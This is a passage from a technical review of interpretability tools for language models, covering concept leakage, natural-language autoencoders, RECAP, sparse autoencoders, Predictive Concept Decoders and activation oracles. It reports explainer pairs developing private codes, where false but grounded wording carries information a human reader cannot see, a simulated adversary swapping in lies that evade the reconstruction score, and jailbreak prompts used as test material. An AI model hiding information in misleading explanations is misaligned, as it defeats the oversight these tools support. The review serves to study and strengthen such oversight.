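Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalize whatever part of a concept's representation its label cannot predict. In one test, the model had to name the shape of an object in a rendered scene, and the labels left out the colours of the floor and wall. The standard model's representation removed 18% of the uncertainty about those colours. The strictest penalty cut this to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on shapes from 100% to 30%, because most of the standard model's success had depended on information outside the labels. On photographs of birds, where the labels are much more informative about the species, the strictest penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

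Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is worth keeping. The proposed training also penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values, to encourage the model to respond properly when an expert corrects a concept. With 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 unlabelled slots, a model trained this way identified 73.3% of birds, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. Both models gave most weight to nearly the same concepts. This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a tool that identifies birds, but an auditor who reads only the 22 concepts will miss whatever passes through the 500 unlabelled slots.

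*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) improves on earlier tests for leakage by retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage in its tests, while an older one leaks strongly through its continuous concept scores. A low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scores almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

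### Stories with five slots

An NLA has no labelled concepts, but researchers can generate all the text that its subject model reads. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generated short stories by filling five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The subject model is an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 120,000 of these stories. The NLA explains the model's activation at one point in the middle of the story, called the tap.

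By the point where the activation is tapped, the model has read the name, place and object. The model uses the name again later, so the activation retains it, while the place and object fade. The activity and ending come later in the story, so the activation cannot contain them. However, the NLA's warm start uses descriptions of whole stories, which teaches the verbalizer to state all five slots confidently. Training then alternates between fitting the reconstructor and reinforcing the verbalizer's best-scoring explanations. A second scenario, set in a marketplace, varies the template and the position of the tap.

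The audit tests one claim at a time. Let r̃ be the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that 0 is the score for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. If *z* is an explanation and *z′* is the same text with claim *c* changed to a false alternative or, if it was already false, to another value, the drop is

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z′)

The claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. This tests only what the reconstructor depends on, not whether the subject model uses the information.

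Claims can be grounded or ungrounded, and true or false, which gives four kinds. An NLA's users hope for claims that are grounded and true. Whether an ungrounded claim is true has little effect on the score. If a claim is grounded but false, the reconstructor is relying on wording that would mislead a human reader, which may be a private code.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's explanation scored 0.94, although it described Mia at the market with a mirror, later painting and finding a shell.

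| Slot | True value | Stated value | Drop when changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, ungrounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | False, ungrounded |

To test the explanation's claim about the place, the audit replaces "market" with another place from the list and runs the reconstructor again. The score falls from 0.94 to about 0.84, so the claim is grounded. It is also false, because the story is set in a forest. The explanation's only true claim, "Mia", makes almost no difference to the reconstruction.

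### Codes that disappear with a new reader

A grounded falsehood might be an approximation. If the activation held only a blurred trace of the forest, "market" might be the closest word available, and any competent reconstructor would make some use of it. To test this, Dingeto repeated the audit with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's messages. On slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor. Another reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

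Private codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with stories and two with the marketplace. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80 on the affected slots. The share of claims that are both grounded and false is at least as large as this gap, because the true claims can account for only part of the grounded ones. The average reconstruction score in these runs was between 0.71 and 0.86 and gave no sign of the problem. The relabelling of an NLA's messages that is possible in theory therefore does occur in training, at least in this small setting.

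The activity slot can hold a code even though the subject model had not yet read the activity. The verbalizer has to write one of eight activity words and can pick the right one only by luck, so its choice can carry up to three bits about something else. If it tends to write "paint" for activations in one region of the space and "juggle" for those in another, the reconstructor can learn this pattern and use it to produce a closer vector, while a human reader would get only the false claim that Mia paints.

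The verbalizers also failed to report information that was present in the activations. In the marketplace, linear probes could recover some slots from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. An auditor who assumed that the model had forgotten any detail that was missing or wrong in an explanation would often be mistaken.

### The audit of a released explainer

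Dingeto applied the same kind of audit to a released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The explanations scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the threshold of 0.05. The figure was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the audit often misses grounded claims. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. The true figure would be about 7.5% if the method were equally sensitive to specific claims, and it could be higher if details are harder to detect than topics.

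Another language model writes the changed version of each claim. The first one Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The final audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

The explanations could reconstruct so well because the score depended mostly on their general meaning.

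| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

A paraphrase should break a code based on exact wording, so this pattern is evidence against such a code. It doesn't rule out a private convention based on topics, which a good paraphrase would preserve.

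The cause also differs. In the sandbox, much of the missing content was in the activation, and the pair used false words to communicate. In Qwen, the activation that the NLA receives seems to lack most of the details. Linear probes recovered specific facts with a chance-corrected accuracy of only about 6%, compared with 18% for the gist at a single position and 50% for the gist averaged over positions. When a false claim had a known correct word, Qwen's output layer ranked that word among its top 50 candidates 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% of the time at layer 27. So a few of the missing details become readable later in the network, but most do not.

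When a separate judge picked the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Dingeto also trained the verbalizer with a reward for grounded clauses. The reward went up, but the audit found no improvement in individual claims, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences.

### Training the subject model instead

These failures led Dingeto to change the subject model, first by training it so that its activations lay closer to their reconstructions. The model predicted text as well as before, but the training removed content that even newly fitted probes could no longer recover. The reconstructions leave out details, so moving the activations towards them erases those details.

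The method that worked is RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It adds linear heads, which are simple predictors attached to the activation, and trains them and the subject model together to keep chosen content readable. The loss is

L = L_text + w · L_heads

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_heads measures the heads' errors about the chosen content, and *w* sets the balance. In the sandbox the chosen content was the slot values. The heads might adapt to the model in a private way too, so Dingeto measured success with new probes that had taken no part in training.

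In all five sandbox runs, these probes recovered the name, place and object perfectly. The text loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.1% on average. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and their claims were grounded under both the original and the independent reconstructor. For the same story about Mia, the explanation correctly named the forest and the compass. It still included an incorrect guess at the ending, but the reconstruction no longer depended on that guess.

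No private codes appeared, even when RECAP covered only one of the slots. Dingeto does not isolate the reason. The true words may now provide so much of the activation that a code has little left to add.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training with heads that detect which of 64 common content words occurred in the last 64 tokens. New probes then detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from about 0.78. The model's loss increased by 0.010 nats, which was within the noise, but with 512 words the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a serious decline in quality.

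Of the words that a new NLA for this model named, 44% had really occurred, compared with 6% for the model without RECAP. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33, so false wording still affected the reconstruction. When a probe found as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of its detections were correct. The verbalizer therefore conveyed only part of the information in the activation, even with a larger reconstructor or a direct reward for truth.

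RECAP is more useful for checking explanations with probes. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaced true words with the false ones that hurt the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying. A probe could still distinguish true from false claims on the RECAP model (an AUC of 0.95), but performed at chance on the ordinary model. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen 64. The chosen words also become harder to read if the model is fine-tuned without the heads. After 250 such steps, a probe's accuracy at identifying a chosen word eight tokens back fell from 99% to 32%. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept it at about 89%.

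RECAP cannot show whether an existing explainer's code matches the variables of an ordinary model, because it changes the model first. Developers also choose which content to keep readable, and the model may not use that content. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the tap, the model's behaviour barely changed, so there was little sign that it used the chosen content, even though the content was present and, in the sandbox, legible.

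### Sparse dictionaries and planted variables

Researchers have run comparable tests on sparse dictionaries, which are closer to PCDs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by adding a few of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries, neither of which is known for a real model.

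When all the planted directions were equally common, the TopK design, which PCDs also use, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in a language model, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. They found mostly the common directions, but auditors often look for rare ones.

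Random directions are easy to plant but don't compute anything. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead trained a language model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at once, so the layer's output is an exact sum of 8 known vectors. Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. For example, after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat", and strongly reversing a neuron associated with hunger makes "eat" much less likely.

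The researchers then tried to recover the 8,192 vectors of one layer. An SAE trained to reconstruct the layer's output found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true ones. A transcoder, which has a similar dictionary but predicts the output from the layer's input, reached 0.709. The transcoder's task is harder, but having to reproduce what the layer does across many inputs seems to rule out some dictionaries that merely reconstruct the output well. An NLA's objective is closer to the SAE's. A PCD predicts the text that follows rather than the subject model's next step, so it may not share the transcoder's advantage.

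Compiled models provide another kind of ground truth. Tracr converts readable code into transformer weights, so researchers know what each part of the model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that a method based on SAEs perfectly identified the relevant attention components in four compiled models, which performed tasks such as sorting and reversing a list. The method identifies which components take part in the computation, but not which variables they hold.

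Tests with known variables also reveal a weakness of probes. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states. When the visible symbols gave good clues to the state, a probe recovered the best possible estimate of it very accurately. The probe did nearly as well on an untrained transformer, because the architecture already preserves recent symbols. Swapping activations was more informative. Replacing an activation with one from a different state changed the trained model's predictions much more than replacing it with one from the same state, but this difference almost vanished when the symbols gave poor clues.

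### How far the small results extend

If a high reconstruction score is compatible with private codes or a mostly wrong dictionary in tests where researchers know every variable, the same score cannot rule out these problems in a large model. Private codes appeared in all five sandbox runs, but this does not imply that most released NLAs use them. The sandbox verbalizer has to fill every slot from a short list, even when its input doesn't contain the answer, and those slots are unusually convenient places for a code. An NLA that writes free text can leave out a missing detail, although the released Qwen version often invents one instead.

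Dingeto's Pythia experiments give some idea of how results change from a sandbox to a language model. RECAP's truth rate fell from nearly 100% to 44%, and its cost increased about tenfold even with a small set of target words. The NLA for the subject model without RECAP also had many grounded falsehoods, so that pattern is not confined to artificial stories. But Pythia-160M is about fifty times smaller than the Llama model that PCDs explain, and most of these measurements come from single training runs.

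The tests of sparse dictionaries have a similar limit. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off. Toy models have known features, but results from them may not generalise, while tests on real models require detailed prior knowledge of how those models perform a task. The sparse language model reduces this problem because it learns from actual text, but its neurons mostly represent grammar, simple story conventions and the states of characters. Its makers say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond its capacity. A character's hunger in a children's story is a much simpler variable than a model's assumption about a user's gender based on indirect evidence.

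## What measurements on Predictive Concept Decoders show

Nobody has a list of the variables inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so researchers cannot check a PCD's dictionary against one, as they can with planted directions or invented languages. Huang and colleagues instead measured how well written descriptions fit the concepts, how much the concepts reveal about users, and how often the decoder gives the right answer. The first measurement tests whether the code is legible, while the other two mostly test whether information is present in the activations and survives the bottleneck.

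### Scoring the concepts

A concept's auto-interp score is the Pearson correlation between its activity on new passages and the activity a fine-tuned simulator predicts from the concept's description. The score is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relation. Huang and colleagues averaged the score over a random sample of 400 concepts.

The correlation can be high even when the description misses something important. Suppose a concept scores 4 on "Luis" and 1 on "he" in the sentence "Yesterday Luis said he left", and zero on the other words. From the description "the name 'Luis'", the simulator predicts 10 for "Luis" and zero for everything else. The correlation is still 0.97, because the measure ignores scale and the largest value dominates. The response to "he" might be the part most useful to the decoder, but omitting it from the description barely lowers the correlation.

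Huang and colleagues call the auto-interp score a measure of precision and pair it with a measure of recall, which tests how much the dictionary covers. They measured recall on SynthSys, the dataset of conversations in which Llama has made an assumption about the user, such as whether the user is married or divorced. For each attribute, they set up a balanced task with two possible answers, fitted a threshold to each concept's activity, and reported the best concept's accuracy on held-out examples.

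Choosing the best of 32,768 concepts can overstate a dictionary's accuracy if the same held-out examples are used to choose the concept and to score it. In that case, even if all the concepts' predictions were random, the best one would be right about 70% of the time on 100 examples and about 57% on 1,000. Dictionaries of equal size would benefit equally, so this affects the absolute accuracy more than comparisons. The test also misses any attribute that the code spreads over several concepts.

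Both measures did worse when many concepts stopped being active. In a run of 72 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in the top 16, the auto-interp score levelled off, and recall fell between 36 and 72 million tokens. With the auxiliary loss, over 90% of concepts stayed active, and both measures improved until about 100 million tokens, then began to level off. Huang and colleagues used the 72-million-token version for their later tests. They also found that more frequently active concepts tend to have better descriptions, so a good average score is weak evidence about the rare concepts that matter most to an auditor.

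### A plateau without a trained decoder

The decoder's loss on web text fell steadily during training, but the encoder's messages stopped becoming easier to describe. The pair may therefore have been drifting towards a private convention. Huang and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out whether the plateau had another cause.

An SAE rebuilds the current token's activations without a language model, whereas a PCD uses a language model as its decoder to predict later tokens. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the PCD's concepts scored higher than those of SAEs with 16 or 50 active entries. With more data, the SAE with 50 active entries overtook the PCD, mainly because the PCD's scores had levelled off.

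Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs on an objective closer to the PCD's. They replaced Llama's layer-15 activations with the SAE's reconstruction and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between Llama's resulting predictions and its original ones. One version compared predictions over the 16 tokens whose activations the SAE had reconstructed, and another over the following 16. Like the PCD, both levelled off at around 72 million tokens, and their recall even fell as the data increased.

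In these SAEs, Llama fills the decoder's role with frozen weights, so it cannot learn new meanings for the SAE's entries. The plateau therefore doesn't require a co-trained decoder, although a PCD could still drift for reasons specific to PCDs.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the KL objective is too easy to satisfy and so gives a weaker training signal than reconstruction. They also note that these SAEs gained less than ordinary ones from having 50 active entries instead of 16, which suggests that a few concepts capture most of what affects the predictions. Alternatively, the quantities that affect Llama's predictions may be harder to put into words than those that make up most of an activation. In that case, a dictionary could get a lower auto-interp score because it is closer to what Llama uses.

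A decoder with a larger adapter has more room to learn unusual meanings for the concepts. If such private conventions were making the concepts harder to describe, scores should fall as the adapter grows. Huang and colleagues varied the adapter's rank in a smaller experiment, with runs of 18 million tokens, and found no clear trend. These runs were short, however, and the conventions might take longer to develop.

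### What a good description cannot show

A high auto-interp score means that a reader can predict from a concept's description which text will activate it. It provides no evidence about whether Llama's later layers use the information the concept represents. Suppose layer 15 encodes whether a passage comes from an online shop, but no later layer uses this information. A concept representing it would still be easy to describe and would score well.

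A code that only passes on the text could also score well. A concept that is active on the token "Jeff" is very easy to describe, so a dictionary could raise its average score if more of its concepts simply recorded tokens. But a quantity that Llama uses, such as the carry in an addition, might score badly because the tokens on which it is active have nothing visible in common.

The auto-interp score is a reasonable measure if the aim is only to let people inspect the features. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* defends that aim against the more ambitious one of solving superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. But researchers need other tests, starting with the decoder's answers, to learn whether the concepts have anything to do with Llama's behaviour.

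### A jointly trained code and a frozen dictionary

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the PCD's decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes in SynthSys and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the other two, gender and age. They compared it with LatentQA, whose decoder has the same design but receives whole activations. With little pretraining the PCD was much less accurate, but from 36 million tokens onwards the two were about equally accurate, so sixteen concepts per token were enough to match whole activations on these questions.

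Huang and colleagues also trained a decoder on messages from their best SAE, keeping the SAE's weights frozen throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. This system performed poorly, and they conclude that the encoder needs to learn jointly with its decoder.

For all three systems, the SynthSys test cannot distinguish a decoder that detects what Llama assumes about the user from one that only recovers the words "user = woman" from the activations. To build SynthSys, researchers ask Llama several questions about each conversation and keep only the conversations in which its answers fit the intended attribute. This ties the labels to Llama's behaviour, but it also removes the cases in which the text suggests one attribute and Llama assumes another, where the two decoders could give different answers.

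The SAE did better than the PCD on one measure in a test with injected concepts. Huang and colleagues took 58 concepts, including oceans, denim and betrayal, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which examined whether models detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. For each concept, GPT-5-mini wrote two short passages with similar wording, only one of which hinted at the concept. Huang and colleagues subtracted Llama's activations on one passage from those on the other to get a vector for the concept. They then added this vector to Llama's activations over the message "Hi." and asked what the assistant was thinking about.

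The PCD's decoder named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did, although it had never trained on altered activations. With more pretraining, it did as well with 16 concepts as with whole activations. Its answers can only have come from the activations. But the injected vector comes from passages about the concept, so the decoder might be detecting the kind of state such passages produce. Its success is not evidence that Llama was using the injected concept for anything.

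Huang and colleagues also tested whether a person could find the answer in the dictionary. They ranked all entries by dot product with the injected vector and had GPT-5-mini judge the descriptions of the top 16. The PCD and the SAE both reliably had at least one related description, but the SAE had more that were directly relevant. They accept that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

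The decoder's replies and the concept descriptions can differ widely. For the Fibonacci vector, a sampled reply from the decoder discusses the Fibonacci sequence and the golden ratio, while a randomly chosen description from the PCD's top 16 concerns a blank token in array-like structures. Other entries in the top 16 may have had better descriptions. The ranking also leaves out the encoder's learned constants and Llama's ordinary activations over "Hi.", so these may not be the 16 concepts that the decoder received.

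### Two explanations for the contrast

The PCD's messages are more useful to a decoder than the SAE's, although a person looking for an injected concept will find the SAE's descriptions more useful. This may be because joint training fitted the PCD's code to its decoder. The SAE's messages might contain the same information about gender and age, but in a form that its decoder never learned to interpret.

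The other explanation is that joint training preserves different information. An SAE uses its active entries for whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. During a question about brain fog, a trace of the user's gender is probably a small part of the activation, so leaving it out adds little error. A PCD has to predict the words that come next, and gender helps it choose between "he" and "she". Its code would then better retain faint information that predicts text, which Llama often uses too.

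LatentQA's results give some support to this second explanation. Its decoder also receives vectors from layer 15 at its own layer 0, and it learns to interpret them well. An SAE's reconstruction approximates the same vectors. If a decoder can answer from the whole activation but not from the approximation, the approximation has most likely lost the relevant information. But the argument is not conclusive, because the reconstruction may also distort the activation in ways that a low-rank adapter cannot correct.

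A decoder may fail to answer a question even when the information is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. Researchers could do the same for a PCD by fitting linear probes for gender and age to the active concepts of both dictionaries. If the probes did equally well on both, the SAE's messages would contain the answers and its decoder would be failing to extract them.

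Another useful comparison would give a decoder a frozen SAE trained on KL divergence. These SAEs preserve what affects Llama's predictions, but they have never adapted to a separate decoder. If the decoder answered well, predictive information would explain most of the PCD's advantage. If it answered badly, joint training would probably be contributing something more. Huang and colleagues froze only their best SAE, which appears to have been a standard one.

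The SAE's advantage with the injected concepts also has several possible causes. Each injected vector is a difference between two activations, and an SAE learns to reconstruct activations. The SAE may also have better descriptions for equally good directions, since the version with 50 active entries ended with higher auto-interp scores. Finally, the two tests cover different concepts, and a dictionary could have excellent entries for denim and handbags but poor ones for assumptions about a user's age.

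### What changes without the bottleneck

In several tests, the PCD's decoder did better when Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and gave it whole activations, which it had never received in training.

| Test | Effect of replacing 16 concepts with whole activations |
|---|---|
| User's gender and age | More accurate after 18 million pretraining tokens, less accurate after 36 or 72 million |
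| Injected concepts | Little difference after enough pretraining |
| Jailbreak template "3 Words" | Detection more than triples |
| Secret hints | The best result of any method |

The jailbreak tests used prompts that had made Llama provide dangerous instructions, built from three templates and 50 harmful actions. The decoder received activations from the prompt but not from Llama's response, and it succeeded if it named the action. On a template called "Dream", the decoder with 16 concepts succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. On "3 Words", the most complicated template, the decoder began to detect the action only at around 72 million pretraining tokens. Increasing the number of concepts to 32 improved detection, but 64 sometimes reduced it, probably because the input then differed too much from the training messages.

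In the hint test, Llama could name 50 large prime numbers only when its prompt contained the answer. Huang and colleagues collected ten replies per number from each method and counted how many revealed that Llama had used the hint. The PCD's decoder with whole activations did best, and LatentQA did almost as well. Llama's own accounts were much less reliable. With 16 concepts, the decoder had some success only after 72 million tokens.

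The results on "3 Words" and on hints show that the bottleneck can drop information the decoder could have used. So an auditor who finds no relevant concept on the list cannot conclude that Llama's activations lack one.

These tests also don't measure false alarms. Llama had used the hint in every case, so a decoder that always reported that Llama had used a hint would have scored 100%. In the jailbreak tests the decoder had to name a specific action, which is harder to guess, but the tests included only prompts that had worked. A decoder that also named the action when Llama had refused would not have scored any lower. Both the action and the hint appear in the text that the encoder covers, so a decoder could succeed by recovering that text.

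Even so, the PCD's decoder often does well with whole activations, which suggests that training did not make the code arbitrary. Before training, each column of W₂ is a copy of the matching row of W₁, so the message is a rough approximation of the activation, made from the 16 random directions that fit it best. The cosine between the message and the activation is about 0.22, whereas two unrelated vectors of this size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. If training had changed the columns into an arbitrary code, a decoder that had learned only that code should fail on whole activations.

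In the jailbreak tests, the Predictive Concept Decoder did substantially better than LatentQA, which has the same architecture except for the encoder and was trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts. The result is good evidence against a wholly private code at the level of vectors. The labels could still be misleading, because the decoder can interpret a vector correctly even when the written description of the concept is wrong.

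### The case of legal liability

The refusal experiment depends on the labels. The decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the 50 cases, when asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or about itself. The concept that seemed to corroborate these mentions in 48 cases is described as covering full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts.

To interpret the figure of 48 out of 50, we need to know how often the same concept is active on harmless requests. The concept responds to full stops, and the example request printed in the paper ends in one. If the others do too, punctuation alone might activate the concept nearly every time. Sixteen of 32,768 concepts are active at each token, so an average concept is active at about one token in 2,000 and would appear in about 0.5% of ten-token prompts. The observed rate is far too high to be a coincidence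 for an average concept, but that comparison doesn't rule out punctuation as the cause.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the concept is highly active on harmless requests, so it is unclear how strongly its activity indicates a harmful one. If it were highly active on 90% of harmless requests, finding it active would multiply the odds that a request is harmful by only 96/90, or 1.07. At 5%, it would multiply them by about 19.

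The concept's presence also does little to explain when the decoder mentions liability. If the decoder did so for 25 of the 50 requests, the concept was active for at least 23 of those and at least 23 of the other 25. The concept's strength might differ between the two groups, or the decoder might need several concepts together to mention liability.

Even a concept that was active only on harmful requests might reflect their subject matter instead of what causes Llama to refuse them. Most of the 50 actions are crimes, and web pages about crimes often go on to mention courts, charges and responsibility. Since the encoder learned to help predict web text, it could well activate a legal concept whenever a request mentions a crime.

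Huang and colleagues treat the match as independent evidence because the descriptions and the decoder's answers come from different mechanisms. The labelling model worked from ordinary web passages and was not given the decoder's answers. The agreement is therefore evidence that the decoder and the labelling model interpret the concept similarly, which bears on whether the code is legible.

Agreement between the decoder's answer and the labels is much weaker evidence about Llama, because both depend on the same message. If the encoder wrongly activated a legal concept, it would mislead both the decoder and the person reading the labels in the same direction. A match could also easily arise by chance, because each request activates up to 16 concepts per token, many of them with broad descriptions, and the researchers looked for a match after seeing the decoder's answer.

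The question may have prompted the answer. A language model asked whether an AI assistant is concerned about itself could mention liability without any information about Llama's state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that activation oracles give vague answers and confidently invent details when pressed for specifics. A PCD's decoder has a similar design and might do the same, though its bottleneck and training differ.

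In their announcement, Huang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and suggest only that liability "may also play a role". For Llama's mistakes in comparing decimals, they can also cite earlier interventions on the model, but they have no such experiment for refusals. No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of PCDs yet.

Researchers could run several checks without intervening on Llama. They could ask the decoder the same question after harmless requests, and after requests that Llama refuses for reasons unrelated to the law. They could also delete the legal concept from the message, or swap in the message from another prompt, and ask again. If the decoder still mentioned liability, the legal concept would not have produced the answer it seemed to corroborate. Huang and colleagues report no test in which they delete or scramble the concepts.

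## Controls that separate the model's activations from the text it read

When a PCD's decoder mentions legal liability, its answer may come from something Llama computed, from the decoder's own inference based on the recovered text, or from a guess. To tell these apart, researchers remove or change one possible source and check whether the answer changes.

### Answering from the text alone

In the simplest control, a language model gets the text that the subject model read, but no activations, and answers the same question as the explainer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) on six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of explainers. In one set, the subject model reads a text that mentions a country, and the explainer must name the country's currency.

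When the subject model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a LatentQA decoder answered an average of 64% of the questions correctly, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that read only the text. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a new prompt without further training, scored 38%. When the subject model was Ministral-8B, the text-only control scored higher than both methods.

The LatentQA decoder must have used the activations, since it had no other access to the text. But it may have used them only to find out which country the text mentioned, and then supplied the currency itself. To test whether this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15, the layer that PCDs read, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This two-step system scored 82% on currencies, where LatentQA scored 79%, and 76% on athletes'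 sports, where LatentQA scored 84%. A PCD's decoder receives much less than whole activations, but 16 concepts per token can still hold enough information to encode the text.

### Whose knowledge the explainer reports

Li and colleagues then taught the subject model facts that the explainer didn't know. They fine-tuned Llama on biographies and interviews of fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version the attributes suited the names, and LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people and trained a new subject model, this fell to 3%. The explainers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned, so the explainers were probably guessing from the names.

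In a third version, both the people and their attributes were fantasy inventions. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had learned these facts. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the invented facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model only | 0% | 0% |
| Subject model and explainer | 24% | 35% |
| Explainer only | 27% | 37% |

The explainers did no worse when the subject model had no knowledge of these people. The last two rows come from a larger dataset with at most ten values per attribute, so some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. But none of the correct answers in the last row can come from the subject model's knowledge.

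The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, because even linear probes trained on the subject model's activations averaged only 25% on the larger dataset. The activations may have held little readable information about these people, in which case a good explainer would also have failed.

An easier control is to run the explainer without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, recommends this as a standard check. Their longer post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes questioning activation oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. The subject model was Qwen3, and the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of it that already knew the facts. The oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them, apparently because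 its training had weakened the censorship. An ordinary Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle.

### The same words in a different state

Another control keeps the words at the measured position fixed and changes what the model read before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 puzzles in two versions, one complete and one missing information the model needed. For example, the complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one only its floor area. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle therefore received activations over the same words in both cases.

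The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time. This result would be stronger if a probe had shown that the activations over these phrases differ in the relevant way. Jakkli and colleagues fit a probe in a related test, where the oracle had to detect when a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. The oracle's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60, and the probe's was 0.77, but they scored the probe on its own training data, which probably inflated its AUC.

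They also edited the model's earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that it would reconsider its answer for a different reason, while keeping the words at the measured position the same. The oracle named the new reason in eight cases, each time by repeating a word that appeared just before that position, which is what text inversion would produce.

Oracles can detect things that aren't in the text. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the subject model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing visibly changed. A language model that read the same writing detected nothing unusual.

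### Random networks and random labels

Dictionaries and probes need controls too, because they can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. They tested each concept's description by asking a language model whether marked tokens fitted it. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

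A random network still responds to the word "security" in a fairly consistent way, so an SAE can find a concept for it and a labelling model can describe that concept. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate a concept. Concepts in later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens, but those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. A PCD concept for the token "Jeff" is therefore weak evidence of anything Llama learned, even if its label scores well. A concept that responds to many ways of indicating that the user is a man would be better evidence.

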